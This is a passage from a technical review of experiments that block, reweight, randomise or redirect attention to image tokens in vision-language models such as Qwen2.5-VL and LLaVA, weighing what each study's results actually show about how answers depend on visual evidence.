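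Osaka and colleagues describe the timing of a block by the number of answer tokens, $\tau$, that the model writes before the block starts. With $\tau = 0$, the block covers the marker that opens the assistant's turn, including the token from which the model predicts the first answer token. With $\tau = 1$, the block first affects the prediction of the second answer token. If the model replies "Yes, the bus is red", this later block might change the explanation but not the "Yes", which is already written.

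Even $\tau = 0$ can be too late, because the question tokens come before the marker. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) blocked the last prompt token from attending to the image in all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B and tested the model on 250 yes/no items. Accuracy did not change when the image came before the question, but it fell by 9.6 points when the question came first. Question tokens placed before the image can't attend to it, so the last token has to gather more of the image information itself.

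The model's accuracy with the image first was only 58.8%, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy therefore had little room to fall, so the flip rate, the share of answers that change, would have been more informative.

To change the answer about the bus in an ordinary prompt, a researcher should edit attention while the model processes the question, in the layers where information moves from the image to the question tokens.

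### Answers that begin with reasoning

If the model reasons before it answers, it decides later and depends on the image for longer. Osaka and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count shapes after reasoning step by step in up to 120 words. Their block stops new tokens from reading the image but keeps everything the model has already computed. Blocking from the start of the answer lowered accuracy by 24 to 28 points on one set of 50 images, depending on the software settings. The loss at $\tau = 32$ was about two thirds of the loss at $\tau = 1$, and by $\tau = 64$ it was small. On TallyQA, the loss had faded by $\tau = 32$.

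The instruction to reason was not enough to cause this. When the researchers kept the instruction but forced the model to start with "Answer:", blocking attention to the image had no observed effect.

The effect of blocking seems to depend on whether the text already states the facts the answer needs. In another task, the model had to count objects of one colour in one quarter of the picture. Blocking just before it wrote the first relevant colour lowered accuracy by 16.7 points, while blocking after it had written enough to determine the count lowered accuracy by 0.0 points. Supplying the colours in the prompt also removed the loss in this model, but a description that left them out did not. These results don't prove that writing the colours caused the change, because the model may have already settled on a count by the time it had written them.

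The effect of blocking the image depends on both the reasoning text and whether the question tokens have already read the image. Osaka and colleagues replayed the same 64 tokens of reasoning with and without letting the question tokens read the image, then blocked the image for the rest of the answer. When the reasoning came from a normal run, blocking lowered the score by 6 points if the question tokens had read the image and by 14 if they had not. When the reasoning came from a run in which the question tokens had not read the image, the drops were 16 and 36 points, respectively.

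*To See or To Please* (2026) measured how much the image changed the probabilities of each next token in seven models. The effect peaked at around the tenth token on average, in responses of 16 to 58 tokens. Later edits to attention therefore tend to have less effect, but the right time to edit a particular answer depends on when the model writes the relevant fact.

### What an unchanged answer shows

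If blocking a connection changes no answers, the model did not need it at those layers and at that moment to answer the questions tested. The model may still use the connection when it isn't blocked, as Qwen3-VL does when it names objects. It may also have read the image earlier or by another route. For example, *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) found that when a prompt contains several questions, the tokens of earlier questions pass visual information to later ones.

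Blocking several connections together can reveal alternative routes from the image to the answer. In the list experiments by Gandikota and colleagues, blocking the last written letter from the image left the model's next answer unchanged in 91.4% of cases. When they also blocked the comma after it, only 18.2% stayed the same. Blocking a connection in too few layers can mislead in the same way. Blocking the comma from attending to the letter in either layers 0 to 24 or layers 20 to 35 left 96.9% of answers unchanged, but blocking it in every layer left 27.4% unchanged.

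Unchanged accuracy is even weaker evidence, because gains and losses can cancel out. When Testa and colleagues blocked the instruction from the video, Qwen's accuracy on spatial pairs rose by 0.06 percentage points, or one pair in 1,600. But 8.2% of its choices flipped, or about 131, with roughly 66 becoming correct and 65 becoming wrong.

Some methods try to correct a model by increasing its attention to the image. Salazar and colleagues point out that many of them act only on the last token, and so only on the direct route. For a question about left and right, they suggest editing the attention from the question tokens to the image, or from the last token to the question, but they did not test either.

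## Correcting wrong answers by moving attention to the evidence

If a model gets a question wrong while attending mostly to irrelevant parts of the image, moving its attention to the evidence might correct the answer. Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tinted Frames* by comparing question formats. They found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attends less to the relevant object when it has to answer yes or no, or choose from a list, than when it can answer freely.

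### One question in three formats

Fan and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to rewrite 10,000 questions from GQA and about 300 from V* so that each had open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice versions. For example, a question about what a chair is made of became "Is the chair made of leather?" and a multiple-choice question with the options leather, fabric, wood and plastic. All three versions depend on the same part of the photograph.

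On GQA, 19% of the model's attention fell inside the box around the relevant object when the question was open-ended, compared with about 12% for yes/no questions and 13% for multiple choice. On V*, the share in these restricted formats was roughly half that for open-ended questions. In the restricted formats, more attention went to visual attention sinks, and the rest was more spread out. The difference between formats emerged in layers 12 to 22. Changing the question itself had about three times as much effect as changing the instruction after it, such as "Answer with Yes or No".

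The question format also affects the answers. Fan and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly in open-ended form and asked them again in yes/no and multiple-choice form. On GQA, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V each got at least one of the two new versions wrong more than 15% of the time. Some of these failures are probably due to faulty rewrites. People who checked samples of the rewritten open-ended questions judged the supplied answer wrong in 3.5% of the yes/no versions and 5.2% of the multiple-choice versions.

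### Attention rollout

The attention shares come from attention rollout, which estimates how much each image token contributes to the answer across all the layers, including through other tokens. Let $W^{(\ell)}$ be the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, in which each row holds the weights that one token gives to the others. Rollout averages it with the identity matrix $I$, because the residual stream also carries each token's own content forward, and then multiplies the layers together:

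$$A^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,W^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)} R^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

Fan and colleagues correct for causal masking, under which more tokens can attend to early tokens than to later ones. They then take the entries that connect the answer's tokens to the image tokens.

Suppose that in layer 1 the word "bus" gives 0.6 of its attention to a bus patch and 0.4 to itself, while the last token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the last token gives 0.5 to "bus" and 0.5 to itself. The last token never attends to the patch, so a plain average of its weights would give the patch zero, but rollout without the correction gives the patch 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075.

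Like an ordinary attention map, rollout leaves out the value vectors and can overstate a patch's effect. Starting the measurement from the answer's tokens also weakens the comparison between formats, because "Leather" may draw more on the image than "Yes" does, regardless of how the model processed the question.

### Restoring the attention

To test whether the lower attention causes errors, Fan and colleagues kept the restricted format and multiplied attention weights in every head and layer, for all tokens after the image. The multiplier was the ratio between the open-ended and restricted rollout values. One edit raised attention to the whole image at the expense of the text. The other raised attention to the correct box at the expense of the rest of the image, so the image's total stayed the same. With a multiplier of 1.5, a head's weights might change as follows:

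| | Correct box | Rest of image | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Whole-image edit | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Box edit | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

Both edits improved accuracy slightly. The next table gives the gains in percentage points.

| | V*, yes/no | V*, multiple choice | GQA, yes/no | GQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image edit | 2.7 | 1.6 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 |
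| Box edit | 2.0 | 2.9 | about 1.3 | about 1.3 |

On V*, these gains are only about five to nine questions, too few to show which edit works better. The difference is clearer on 10,000 GQA questions, where the box edit corrected about 130 more answers than it spoiled, and the whole-image edit corrected about 20 more than it spoiled. Where the attention falls therefore seems to matter more than how much the image receives in total. An exception in Gemma 3 also suggests this, because yes/no questions sometimes raised the model's total attention to the image but still lowered its attention to the relevant box.

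The edits show that misplaced attention is one cause of the lost accuracy, but they do not establish Fan and colleagues' claim that it is the principal cause. The gain of 1.3 points is small when models fail to repeat more than 15% of their correct answers. Fan and colleagues also do not report a test with a random box of the same size.

### Why correcting is harder than redirecting

A correction can only help where the model was wrong, so these gains are not directly comparable to the much larger effect of the gaze-head edit, which moved 83.1% of descriptions to a chosen comic panel. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers 67% of the original V* questions correctly, so an edit could add at most 33 points there. If its accuracy on the rewritten questions is similar, a gain of 2.9 points removes about 9% of the errors.

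The comic-strip questions were also open-ended, whereas here the model has to read a small detail correctly once it attends to it. The box edit is much weaker too, raising the box's weight by perhaps a half. *Seeing but Not Believing* found that in many errors the deeper layers already attend to the evidence, so extra attention to the same place may do little to correct them.

The box edit isn't a practical way to correct a model because it requires knowing the correct region in advance. Setting the multiplier also requires running the model on the open-ended question, and one could use the answer from that run instead.

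### Learned prompt tokens

Fan and colleagues therefore trained a substitute that needs no box when the model is in use. They insert eight learned vectors between the question and the answer instructions, using one set for yes/no questions and another for multiple choice. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this adds about 57,000 trained parameters, while the model's own stay fixed.

Another language model rewrote 10,000 training examples into the three formats. Training pushes both the total attention to the image and its distribution over the patches towards the open-ended pattern. It also rewards correct answers. Examples get more weight when the model is confident in the right answer, because the attention pattern from a wrong answer could be a poor guide.

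The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Gemma 3 12B | GLM-4.1V-9B | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | +1.29 | +3.00 | +0.43 | +2.58 | +2.15 |
| HRBench8k | +1.25 | +0.63 | +0.50 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| RealWorldQA | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.46 | +2.74 | +1.14 |
| MMMU-Pro | +0.17 | −0.81 | +0.40 | +0.05 | +0.17 |
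| POPE | +0.35 | −1.28 | +0.30 | +0.97 | +0.15 |
| HallusionBench | +1.58 | +3.79 | +0.10 | −2.73 | +1.26 |

All five models also improved on a seventh benchmark, MME, so 27 of the 35 scores rose, three stayed the same and five fell. Every model improved on V*, as expected if the tokens help the model find small objects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost almost as much on HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions, as it gained on RealWorldQA.

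The attention part of the training seems to matter. Across four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 62.45 without the tokens, 64.03 with them and 62.61 when the training rewarded only correct answers. But the result depends heavily on the number of tokens. With 4, 12 or 16 instead of 8, the average was between 62.39 and 62.90, close to the average without tokens. Fan and colleagues compared these settings on the same benchmarks they used to report the gains, which probably overstates the gains.

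### Raising attention at the right word

Some words in a model's answer depend on the image more than others. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) gave models a photograph of fruit and an unrelated arithmetic puzzle, and asked them to name the fruit, then solve the puzzle. Attention to the image peaked as the models wrote the fruit's name, and attention to the puzzle peaked as they wrote the number.

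Gupta and colleagues then blocked all tokens after the image from attending to the image at the step where the model names the fruit. Accuracy fell from 64.9% to 15.0% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and from 65.3% to 28.5% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Blocking attention to the image during the words "The fruit in the image is" did not lower accuracy in any of the four models tested.

The models failed in different ways. LLaVA-OneVision-7B often answered "banana" or "apple". The 0.5B version named the fruit with nouns from the puzzle, such as "cats" or "exit C". In roughly 44% of cases, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered that there was no relevant image. Some answers recovered once the block ended, such as one from Qwen2.5-VL-3B that called the fruit "not oranges; it is a close-up of oranges".

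This loss is much larger than in the experiments where the question tokens had already taken in information from the image. One reason may be that the Qwen2.5-VL prompts put the image after the question. That can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-OneVision's prompts put the image first, and its 7B version still fell to 33.4% when Gupta and colleagues blocked only the token that produces the fruit's name.

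They next tried raising attention, using pictures whose captions gave the wrong spatial relation. The model had to state the relation in the picture and then the one in the caption. At the first token of the picture's relation, they multiplied the attention weights on the whole image in every head and layer, and renormalised. At the first token of the caption's relation, they did the same for the caption.

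The edit is strong. LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave the image 7.56% of its attention on average, and the multiplier was 50, so the image's share at that average becomes

$$\frac{50 \times 0.0756}{50 \times 0.0756 + 0.9244} \approx 0.80$$

The table shows how often the models stated the picture's relation correctly.

| Model | No boost | Image boosted throughout | Boost at the relevant word |
|---|---|---|---|
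| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 24.3% | 15.1% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 31.3% | 31.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.7% | 29.0% | 59.3% |

Boosting attention to the image throughout the answer also lowered accuracy on the half drawn from the caption, from 81.4% to 30.7% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This comparison used the same high strength at every word, so it doesn't show that a mild constant boost would do harm.

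LLaVA-OneVision-7B gained the most because it had been attending mainly to the caption when it should have been describing the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B already attended to the right source at each step and gained only 3.6 points. The edit mostly determines which of two conflicting sources the model uses, so the task is closer to redirecting attention than to finding a missed detail. The edit relies on a fixed answer pattern to identify when each source is needed, and because it boosts attention to the whole image, it can't direct the model to a particular object.

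### Reweighting attention for counting

Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, compared the unedited model with 18 attention edits on drawings of up to 50 shapes on patterned backgrounds. Some edits change attention to the whole image. Others use outlines from a segmentation program to double attention to the objects, and some of these also halve attention to the background. The edits cover all layers or only the early, middle or late ones. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the "late" group ends at layer 31, which leaves out the last four of the model's 36 layers.

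The table gives the share of exactly correct counts for some of the edits, including results on real photographs from the FSC-147 collection.

| Edit | Qwen3-VL-8B, drawings | Qwen3-VL-8B, photographs | Kimi-VL-A3B, drawings | Kimi-VL-A3B, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 22.0% | 32% | 16.0% |
| Whole image doubled, all layers | 7% | 23.4% | 16% | 20.0% |
| Attention only to the image, all layers | 0% | 0.0% | 2% | 20.0% |
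| Objects doubled, early layers | 35% | 22.4% | 29% | 18.4% |
| Objects doubled, background halved, middle layers | 10% | 12.0% | 24% | 16.3% |
| Objects doubled, background halved, late layers | 35% | 26.0% | 30% | 14.3% |
| Image attention lowered early, raised late | 37% | 24.0% | 26% | 26.0% |
| Image attention raised early, lowered late | 37% | 16.3% | 20% | 20.0% |

Sengupta and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that reliable improvement depends critically on outlines of the objects. On the drawings, Qwen3-VL did best with the two edits in the last rows, which use no outlines and change attention in opposite directions. If opposite edits help equally, the gain probably doesn't come from better-placed attention. All 18 edits lowered Kimi-VL's accuracy on the drawings. The supplement to *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* shows no edit that raised the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B's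 accuracy more than one point above the original 19%.

The middle layers, which earlier experiments found important for moving image information into the text, were the most fragile in Qwen3-VL, even when the edit targeted the right objects. Accuracy can also get worse while average error improves. Halving Kimi-VL's attention to the whole image reduced its average relative error on the drawings from 14% to 9%, but the share of exactly correct counts fell from 32% to 20%.

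### Strengthening and weakening selected heads

Another approach leaves the attention weights unchanged and scales the outputs of selected heads. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, replaced each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. They labelled heads positive if replacing them most lowered this probability on questions the model had answered correctly, and negative if replacing them most raised it on questions the model had answered wrongly. They then scaled up the outputs of positive heads, to at most double, and scaled down those of negative heads, in some cases to zero.

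On 12,647 yes/no questions from GQA, suppressing harmful attention heads and strengthening useful ones raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.5% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 87.0% to 91.7% in InstructBLIP-7B. Removing ten random heads changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Removing only the ten most negative heads raised accuracy to 88.5% and 90.9%, about four fifths of the full gain, so most of the benefit came from suppressing harmful heads.

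Wang and colleagues chose the heads using questions that were also in the test, but this overlap explains little of the gain. When they chose heads using a random 20% of the questions, LLaVA still improved from 83.6% to 88.4%. The gain was much smaller on a different dataset, POPE, where the heads chosen on GQA added 0.8 to 1.8 points.

Some of the improvement may come from correcting a bias towards "no". The same three heads in LLaVA's last layers were negative for questions about attributes, objects and relations, and on POPE the edited model answered "yes" more often when an object was present. But Wang and colleagues also report better results on COCOQA, whose questions are open-ended, so correcting this bias is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

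### Highlighting the evidence in the picture

The method in *Seeing but Not Believing* uses the model's attention to edit the picture, then asks the question again. It uses about 100 examples with marked evidence to find the tenth of the layers whose attention best matches it. For a new question, it averages the attention from those layers, removes isolated bright patches, smooths the result and darkens the rest of the picture:

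$$\text{new pixel} = (0.5 + 0.5\,e) \times \text{old pixel}$$

Here $e$ is the smoothed attention score. A pixel keeps its full brightness at a score of 1 and half of it at a score of 0, so the surroundings stay visible. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the map matched human evidence boxes with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for attention averaged over all layers.

Across eight models, the average share of exactly correct answers on four tests of reading text in documents and photographs rose by 3.6 to 11.1 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 73.4% to 78.4%. These gains are mostly larger than those from the box edit, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Darkening the picture also weakens distracting details before the image encoder processes them, which the box edit can't do.

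The highlight may not explain all of the improvement. The second prompt restricts the model to words from the picture, especially the highlighted part, which could increase exact matches by itself. In a separate test, a prompt to focus on the evidence had little effect on exact matches, but it didn't include that restriction. The study reports no test of the same prompt with a random highlight.

The largest gain, 11.1 points, came when LLaVA-NeXT-7B was given pictures highlighted using another model's attention. Extracting attention maps from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models took too much memory, so all four received pictures highlighted by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their results show that attention from a model that reads images better can help another model, but not that the second model had already found the evidence. They also suggest that the method could be used with hosted models, since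 only the model that makes the highlights needs to expose its attention.

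## Answers that survive random attention or missing evidence

Moving a model's attention to the evidence corrects only a small share of its mistakes, possibly because many attention heads contribute so little to the answer that it hardly matters where they attend. Xi and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested this by replacing the attention of selected heads with random numbers. They reported that four models scored about as well as before, and usually slightly better.

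### Random numbers in place of attention

Xi and colleagues replaced the attention scores of selected heads with Gaussian random numbers. They drew the numbers once for each input and used the same ones in every selected head and layer. Tokens still could not attend to later tokens, and the model computed value vectors and ran its feed-forward networks as usual.

They ranked the heads in each layer by how much the last token attended to text rather than to the image, and selected a band from the middle of the ranking. Layer numbers in this table start at zero.

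| Model | Layers with noise | Heads with noise in those layers | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1 to 27, all but the first | 30% | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18 to 23, out of 32 | 60% | 11% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21 to 27, the last quarter | 30% | 7.5% |

They also used layers 1 to 27 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The next table gives the scores without and with noise. VMCBench combines 20 older datasets into 9,018 multiple-choice questions, 3DSRBench has questions about positions in three dimensions, and MathVista has mathematics problems with figures.

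| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 86.13 → 87.40 | 86.54 → 87.51 | 74.38 → 75.02 | 86.21 → 87.28 |
| RealWorldQA | 59.35 → 60.52 | 65.75 → 66.54 | 47.71 → 47.58 | 56.73 → 59.09 |
| 3DSRBench | 53.46 → 53.85 | 55.63 → 56.56 | 47.53 → 48.81 | 55.54 → 56.72 |
| MMMU | 47.78 → 48.29 | 51.77 → 51.76 | 34.12 → 35.23 | 41.51 → 40.99 |
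| VMCBench | 72.31 → 72.66 | 74.34 → 74.76 | 48.71 → 50.70 | 66.79 → 67.80 |
| HallusionBench | 66.97 → 69.09 | 69.19 → 70.35 | 41.63 → 42.69 | 46.94 → 47.03 |
| MathVista | 61.5 → 61.6 | 63.3 → 62.9 | 21.9 → 22.9 | 63.7 → 64.3 |

Noise raised 24 of the 28 scores. The largest gain was 2.36 points, or 18 of RealWorldQA's 765 questions, and the largest loss was 0.52 points. The gains are probably overstated, because Xi and colleagues chose the layers and heads that scored highest on VMCBench, which includes questions from RealWorldQA, MMMU and MathVista. The results are good evidence that noise in these heads does little harm to average accuracy, but weaker evidence that it helps.

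Xi and colleagues conclude that much of the model's visual attention is redundant. They also measured how much each component changes the set of directions that the tokens' vectors occupy, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.06 for attention and 0.21 for feed-forward networks, so attention mostly redistributes information already in the tokens. Attention can still be necessary, since redistribution includes carrying the colour of a bus from an image token to the last token of the prompt.

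### Which heads the model can spare

The result depends heavily on which heads receive the noise. The table shows VMCBench accuracy when the noise is applied to heads from different parts of the ranking, in the same layers as before.

| Heads with noise | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.34 | 48.71 | 66.79 |
| The 30% that attend most to text | 70.35 | 46.78 | 47.26 |
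| 30th to 60th percentile | 74.76 | 49.87 | 67.80 |
| 60th to 90th percentile | 74.06 | 48.90 | 67.76 |
| All | 70.98 | 47.05 | 30.14 |

LLaVA-OneVision can lose either of the two less text-focused groups without harm, but its accuracy falls by more than half when noise is added to every head in those seven layers. This would happen if several heads could supply the same information, because the model could then do without any one group as long as the others still worked.

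Early layers are more sensitive to noise. Noise in layers 2 to 7 lowered LLaVA-1.5's VMCBench accuracy from 48.71% to 36.34%, and noise in the first seven layers lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 66.79% to 52.05%.

Models that reason in writing before answering are also more fragile. When every attention head in layers 1 to 27 was replaced, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored 71.0%, but three reasoning models of the same size and architecture scored between 8.6% and 15.1%. Guessing would normally score higher than that, so the reasoning models had probably stopped producing readable answers. A disturbance has more chances to build up over a long response than over a single-letter answer.

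It is unclear from the written method whether the noise replaced only the attention between image tokens or also the attention from text. With noise in every head of 27 of its 28 layers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered 91.7% of the TextVQA questions correctly. It could hardly have read words in a photograph with entirely random attention in those layers, so the noise probably left some connections unchanged. But the collapse of LLaVA-OneVision is hard to explain unless the noise also reached the text tokens, so the edit may have covered different connections in the two models.

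Removing the heads that contribute most has a much clearer effect. In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), removing the top 20 visual heads lowered answer accuracy to 68%. With 50 removed, the model's captions relied heavily on what such pictures usually show. Xi and colleagues instead kept the band of heads in which noise did the least damage.

### Why noise is a weak test of redirection

Random attention spreads a head's weight across many tokens instead of directing the model to one wrong place. Suppose a head can read 1,000 tokens and its random scores have a standard deviation of 1. After the softmax, each token has an expected weight of 0.1%, and even the highest-scoring token typically gets only about 1.5%. The head then copies roughly the average of everything it can read, which contains little information about any particular patch. Other heads can still supply the right answer, and the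 noisy heads provide no consistent evidence for a wrong one. The gaze-head edit, by contrast, makes 100 heads read the same comic panel, so they all supply information about that panel.

Where attention was placed still mattered a little in these experiments. Xi and colleagues also replaced the scores with a fixed map that favours patches with strong edges and varied brightness, regardless of the question. This map scored higher than noise in 21 of the 28 comparisons.

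Moving attention in a definite direction can have opposite effects on different tests. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) describes moving attention weight between the standing instructions, the image and the text in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Moving weight from the instructions to the text gave the largest improvement on HallusionBench but the worst result on MME. On POPE, where half the correct answers are "no", taking weight from the instructions helped only on the adversarial set, one of the benchmark's three.

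The average scores don't show how many individual answers stayed the same under the noise, because gains and losses can cancel out. Xi and colleagues don't report how often answers changed.

### Blurring the region that the question asks about

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, left the model's attention alone and blurred the evidence in the picture. If $p(t)$ is the probability of each possible next token $t$ with the intact image, and $p_{\text{blur}}(t)$ is its probability after the relevant region has been blurred, the Visual Sensitivity Index is the KL divergence between the two distributions:

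$$\text{VSI} = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p_{\text{blur}}(t)}$$

The index is 0 if the blur changes nothing. Zhang counts a sample (one image with its question) as insensitive if its index is below 0.05. If "yes" and "no" are the only options and the blur lowers "yes" from 90% to 80%, the index is 0.037, so the sample counts as insensitive. If "yes" falls from 90% to 70%, the index is 0.116. A fall from 55% to 45% gives 0.020, so the sample counts as insensitive even though the model's preferred answer changes.

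Zhang tested six models on POPE, HallusionBench and MMVP, which tests basic visual features. Between 40% and 97% of samples were insensitive, depending on the model and benchmark.

As a control, Zhang blurred the whole image for 200 samples in Qwen3-VL-8B. Only 6.0% of the samples were insensitive to this, compared with 41.5% when Zhang blurred just the relevant region and 42.0% when Zhang covered part of the image instead of blurring it. The model therefore uses the image, but its answer often doesn't depend on the region Zhang selected. Zhang doesn't report a matching test that blurs an irrelevant region.

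### Errors in finding the region

An object detector searches the image for the main noun in the question, and a segmentation program traces the object. When the detector finds nothing, Zhang blurs the whole image. This happened for about 19% of samples from HallusionBench, which has many questions about charts, and for less than 3% of samples from POPE and MMVP.

Half of POPE's questions name an object that isn't in the picture, which makes the low failure rate on POPE less reassuring. If Zhang's sample has the same balance, the detector must have marked something else in nearly all of the pictures without the named object. When the question is about a missing spoon and the blur covers a fork, a model that keeps answering "no" is correct, but the sample may count as insensitive.

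Faulty output may inflate the figures further, because a model that produces the same meaningless text with or without the blur would look insensitive to it. On POPE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got stuck repeating a meaningless token for 333 of 500 questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B produced degenerate output for 141. Zhang excluded these cases when measuring accuracy but kept them when calculating the index.

The share of insensitive samples also depends on the cut-off. In the 200-sample test, lowering the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces the share from 41.5% to 24.5%. The range of 40% to 97% therefore measures how often this particular blur had little effect, and probably overstates how often the models did not use relevant evidence.

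Different models tended to be insensitive to blurring on the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang infers that insensitivity is largely a property of the sample. That is plausible if some pictures contain the evidence more than once or make the answer easy to guess. But the procedure for finding the region to blur does not depend on the model, so a misplaced blur would also make the models agree.

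Lan and colleagues provide better evidence that some answers survive missing evidence, because they used only questions about objects that were in the image. They replaced each object with an unrelated one, then asked about the original. The correct answer was always "no", but Qwen3-VL-4B still said "yes" in 27% of cases and LLaVA-1.5-7B in 63%. The rest of the scene may have made the original object seem likely, as a baseball field does for a glove.

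Lan and colleagues also deleted a random 75% of the image tokens before they reached the language model. This lowered these two models' accuracy on POPE by only about 3%, whereas removing the whole image lowered it to 50%, the level of guessing. The remaining quarter was evidently enough to answer most of the questions, so editing attention to a few tokens might well not change the answer.

### What the image encoder registers

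A blur could also leave an answer unchanged because it did not show up in the encoder's features. To test this, Zhang took the 83 samples from the 200-sample test to which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive. For each of the six models, Zhang trained a simple classifier on the encoder's features to tell blurred images from intact ones, then tested it on held-out images. The classifiers were right 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the blur changed the models' top answer token in only 2% to 11% of these samples.

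Zhang interprets this as a failure to pass visual information from the encoder to the answer. But a person can see that a spoon is out of focus and still recognise it as a spoon, in which case the answer should stay the same. The classifier shows that the blur affects the encoder's output, but not that the effect was relevant to the question.

Zhang also subtracts the share of changed tokens from the classifier's accuracy and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 in every model. This gap exaggerates the problem, because a classifier that only guessed would still leave one of about 0.4 to 0.5. Qwen3-VL-8B changed its top token in only 2 of 83 samples, partly because Zhang chose samples for which that model's output had barely moved. The other five models changed theirs in 5 to 9 samples, so the selection doesn't fully explain the low rates of change.

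Insensitivity is not a reliable sign of error either. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of the fifth of samples with the lowest index and on none of the fifth with the highest. On MMVP the relationship reversed, and the model was wrong on 15.0% of the lowest fifth and 25.0% of the highest. Across the three benchmarks, Zhang found only 11 cases in which Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B were all confidently wrong and all among the least sensitive to the blur.

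### A model with only one route for the image

If attention edits fail because of redundancy, they should work better in a model with only one route for image information. Rahmanzadehgervi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *TAB*, built such a model for the narrow task of describing what changed between two pictures.

They started from an existing model and replaced the last attention layer of its image encoder, which had 12 heads, with a layer that has one. They also removed the skip connection that lets information bypass this layer. Each picture has a summary token that reads the patches of the other picture, and only the two summaries go on to the language model. A gate multiplies a summary token's attention weights $A$ by the total weight that it gives to the $n$ image patches:

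$$A' = A \times \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i$$

If the patches get no attention, the total is zero and no visual information passes through. During training, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also rewarded the head for attending to the patch that overlapped most with the changed object. For comparison, they gave the original 12-head layer the same attention training.

The table shows results on photographs in which an image-editing program had added or removed one object. Its first three columns give the share of changed pairs for which the caption reported a change.

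| Model | No edit | All patches set to zero | Attention moved to the correct patch | Object named correctly, before and after moving attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 99.93% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 88.92% → 91.49% |
| 12 heads | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% | 89.78% → 89.80% |

Setting attention to zero made the one-head model always predict that nothing had changed, but barely affected the 12-head model's captions. On computer-generated scenes, the same edit lowered the one-head model's score from 94.3% to 0% and left the 12-head model's score at 95.0%.

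The zero result follows almost directly from the design, because the gate had closed the only route. Naming the object is a harder test. Moving attention to the correct patch fixed 23% of the one-head model's naming errors, so even in this model most of those errors had another cause. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues made this edit only when the original caption was wrong, so they did not test whether it would spoil correct captions.

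Even without the special attention training, moving the one-head model's attention raised correct naming from 86.86% to 91.24%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that the single head is the main reason the edits work, but they also removed the skip connection and added the gate. A skip connection lets information bypass the attention layer however many heads it has, so removing the connection may have mattered just as much.

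The single route did not lower caption quality with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, but it did on two of the three datasets with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A general-purpose model such as Qwen3-VL-8B is far less constrained because it passes hundreds of image tokens through 1,152 attention heads.

### Heads that can steer an answer without being needed

The heads that can change an ordinary model's answer may not be the ones it normally relies on. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested these two properties separately in Qwen3-VL-8B.

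The steering test used four photographs in a two-by-two grid and a question whose answer was the letter of one photograph. It directed the attention of 100 heads to the correct photograph, then to a wrong one, using the same strong bias as the gaze-head experiments. The score is the probability of the correct letter in the first case minus its probability in the second. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give a score of 0.6.

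An experiment tested whether the model needs the heads by blocking them from attending to the image while the model chose the name of the object in a single photograph. The score is the drop in the probability of the right answer, minus the drop when the photograph showed something unrelated.

The table compares two ways of choosing heads. The gaze-head method ranks them by attention from the last prompt token. The other method ranks them by attention from the words of a request such as "Find the truck".

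| Heads chosen by | Images used to choose them | Need | Steering | Steering, average of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze-head method | Comics | −0.009 | −0.003 | −0.039 |
| Gaze-head method | Photographs | −0.002 | 0.159 | 0.092 |
| Words of the request | Comics | 0.116 | 0.173 | −0.086 |
| Words of the request | Photographs | 0.126 | 0.148 | 0.147 |

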